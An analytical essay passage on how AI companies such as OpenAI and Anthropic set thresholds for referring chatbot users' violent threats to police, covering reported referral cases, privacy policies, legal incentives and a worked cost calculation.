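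ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and attacks are very rare, so even an accurate reviewer would mostly flag people who will never hurt anyone. Referring someone to the police discloses their private messages and identifying details. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, partly because they think nobody will read them. Some of these messages describe violent fantasies that frighten the writer, who has no wish to act on them.

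People who tell a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts may be looking for help, but they have a reason to stop if an honest message is likely to lead to a visit from armed officers. If they stop, the chatbot can't calm them or direct them to a helpline, and the company's classifier has no message to check. Those most willing to change what they write may include some of the dangerous people, as with the word-sensitive filters in the section on high-stakes conversations.

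Futurism asked how OpenAI would protect people from *swatters*, who make violent threats in someone else's name so that the police will raid that person's home. A lower threshold makes swatting easier because the impostor has to write less to trigger a referral. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would work out a user's location. An internet address can identify a household, but not which person in it wrote the message.

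These arguments support a high threshold for sending the police to someone's home, but they give less reason to set a high threshold for milder responses. For example, OpenAI's later system for flagged accounts can add monitoring or limit what the model will do, which burdens the user less than a police visit and lets reviewers gather more evidence.

### Anthropic's referrals

News reports in 2026 described several referrals by AI companies and what happened after each one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* covers the first four cases in the table, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) covers the last.

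| Date of messages | Chatbot | Reported content | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | ChatGPT | Killing an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| 11 August | Claude | Shooting at a nearby elementary school in San Antonio | Arrest on a felony charge |
| 14 August | Claude | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive, with a claim to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge |
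| 26–27 September | Claude | Shooting up a Florida sheriff's office, then a mention of a new gun | Arrest on a felony charge |
| 24 November | Claude | Blowing up Anthropic's headquarters | Home search in South Korea, no explosives found, charges under consideration |

Anthropic made at least three of these referrals. In the San Antonio case the FBI alerted the local police, but Tom's Hardware doesn't say who alerted the FBI.

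The Florida case followed the usual two stages. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the woman's messages, and reviewers then decided to tell the police. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* reports that the reviewer judged the threat credible. The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Florida law makes a written threat itself a felony if another person may view it, so a conviction would show that her message met that definition. Neither the charge nor a conviction would show whether she would have attacked anyone, so an operator couldn't count either as a prevented shooting. Measuring precision by arrests or convictions has the same weakness, because it measures which messages break the law.

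It is also unclear whether a private message to a chatbot meets that definition. One argument that it does is that Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations, so another person may view them. South Korean police faced a similar question about the November threat, which the man had sent to the threatened company's own chatbot.

In the San Francisco case, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that draws on the San Francisco Standard's reporting. A spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards had worked "as intended". If the danger had been imminent, the police might have learned of it too late, so a referral standard based on urgency needs reviewers who work at weekends.

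Anthropic also declined to show San Francisco police the messages, citing internal policy, according to Boguslaw, a reporter for *The American Prospect* who is critical of the company's security work. Officers had to rely on Anthropic's summary and couldn't judge the wording themselves. Anthropic did send the South Korean man's messages to the FBI, so its practice seems to vary.

That man said he had been swearing at Claude as a joke because he disliked its answers. Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, but South Korean police didn't reach his home until eight days after he wrote the message. The police kept a tactical unit on standby, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

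Two of Anthropic's three known referrals concerned threats against the company or its chief executive. Five news stories are too few to show that Anthropic reports such threats more readily than others, and threats to a famous company are more likely to make the news. But Anthropic bears the loss when it is the target, so under the cost rule its threshold for these cases would be lower unless it weighs other people's safety as heavily as its own.

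Anthropic may also know more about the people who threaten it. It told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. This history can help a reviewer tell a single outburst from a pattern. Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime" and links it to Anthropic's monitoring of activists and protests. That monitoring shows that a safety process can extend to people who haven't threatened anyone.

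### What Anthropic has published about its standard

Anthropic has published several rules for giving user data to the authorities:

| Document | When Anthropic may disclose data |
|---|---|
| Privacy policy, December 2024 | If it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect anyone's health and safety |
| Privacy policy, September 2026 | If it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property |
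| Policy on government requests | In an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, if prompt disclosure may avert it |
| Report on government requests, July to December 2025 | If it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury |

Only the third rule mentions imminence, and it is an exception to Anthropic's rule that governments need a subpoena, a warrant or another valid legal order. The last two rules concern requests from the authorities, but in San Francisco and Florida Anthropic contacted the police on its own initiative. The privacy policy is therefore the closest published guide to when it makes such reports. The policy covers damage to property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent, so on paper it permits many more reports than OpenAI's original standard did.

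Before the 2026 wording took effect, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, listed privacy advocates' concern that Anthropic had removed a formal legal threshold for disclosures to the police. But Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) already allowed disclosures for safety reasons without a legal demand. The 2026 wording narrows that allowance by requiring *serious* harm but broadens it by including property.

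All of these rules set out what Anthropic may do, but not how likely the harm has to be, who makes the decision or how quickly. OpenAI's phrase "imminent and credible risk" is vague, but it sets two conditions that reviewers can check and critics can use to test a decision.

The published counts don't show the total number of referrals. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from governments, but it doesn't count referrals the company makes on its own. The 2026 figures give bans, appeals and reports to NCMEC, but no number for threats of violence. The three known referrals could be most of the total or a tiny part of it. Boguslaw says Anthropic now makes routine reports to police departments across the country, which suggests there have been more.

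### How laws and lawsuits move the thresholds

US law gives companies strong reasons to report child abuse material. A company can be fined for knowingly failing to report it, but faces little legal risk for sending a useless tip in good faith, and the police pay for the investigation. If Meta's reviewers are unsure about an image, Meta usually risks less by reporting it than by holding it back. Sinha's explanation for the over-reporting fits these incentives.

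US law lets a company voluntarily give users' messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, but there is no general federal duty to report threats of violence. Other users also learn from each referral that people may read their conversations. A company that cared only about its reputation for privacy would therefore set a high threshold for referrals until a missed case became public.

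Lawsuits may now push these thresholds down. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, citing a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and later asked a judge for a temporary injunction. British Columbia sued the company in September for not warning police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If courts make companies pay for attacks they could have reported, but not for harm to people they wrongly report, companies will have the same incentive to over-report that Meta has with child abuse.

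Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) would instead make operators publish digital safety plans. According to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*, the plans would cover companies' policies and statistics on reportable events, without creating a duty to report. This would put less direct pressure on the threshold than a fine for each missed case. It could still expose companies to lawsuits, because a plaintiff could compare what a company did with what it promised in its plan.

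Neilson writes in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that the bill would also require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury. An interruption is much less disruptive than a police visit, so a lower threshold is easier to justify. Neilson, whose organisation is campaigning against the bill, objects that a service would have to monitor every conversation to find the ones the law covers. He expects companies to err on the side of caution, to the detriment of users.

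Large services already scan conversations automatically, so there may be less extra scanning than Neilson suggests. His point about caution is stronger, because if the law penalises only missed cases, a company can protect itself by interrupting many people who are writing fiction or asking for help. The effect on those people depends on whether the interruption offers them support or just ends the conversation.

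### Judging a threshold from one known miss

The reviewers in June 2025 had to choose without knowing whether this user would hurt anyone. Their decision naturally looks like an obvious mistake after the shooting, because people now know what the user did. Nobody examines the accounts of people who wrote similar things and then hurt no one, because no event draws attention to them.

Suppose OpenAI bans 2,000 accounts a year for violent content that names no target or time, and the police spend ten hours investigating each referral. All figures in this example are invented. Referring every account would take the police 20,000 hours, roughly the yearly work of 12 officers. If 20 of the users would otherwise kill someone, the police would investigate 100 people for each potential killer, or 2,000 if there were only one.

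The cost rule can say which of these is worthwhile. Let a referral cost $1,000 in police time and do $5,000 of harm, on average, to the person investigated. Suppose the attack would kill eight people, valued at $10 million each, and a referral has a 10% chance of preventing it. The referral is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above

6,000/(0.1 × 80,000,000) = 0.075%,

or about one in 1,300. With 20 future killers among the 2,000 users, the probability is 1%, and OpenAI should refer them all. With one, it is 0.05%, and it should refer none of them unless it has more information. A single known shooting is consistent with both.

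The cut-off also depends heavily on how likely a referral is to prevent the attack. If that chance were only 1%, the cut-off would rise to 0.75%. Nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a report in June 2025, and a visit that month might have had no effect on events eight months later.

The low cut-offs support one criticism of OpenAI's original standard. When an attack could kill several people, a referral can be worthwhile even if the probability is far too small for anyone to call the threat credible or imminent. But to apply such a cut-off, reviewers would need calibrated estimates of probabilities around one in a thousand, and they have almost no outcome data to learn from.

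Apparent false alarms need the same caution. The San Francisco and South Korean men both said they were joking, but neither case shows by itself that Anthropic's threshold is too low. Someone who had made a real threat would also have good reason to call it a joke afterwards, and a search that finds no explosives can't prove that the writer never considered using them.

To compare thresholds, a company would have to count the cases its reviewers considered referring, those it referred, and what the police found. It could also check the names of later attackers against accounts it had reviewed and decided not to report. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account by checking a name the police had released. Doing this for every serious attack would reveal more misses, but only among attackers whose names became public and whose accounts could be traced.
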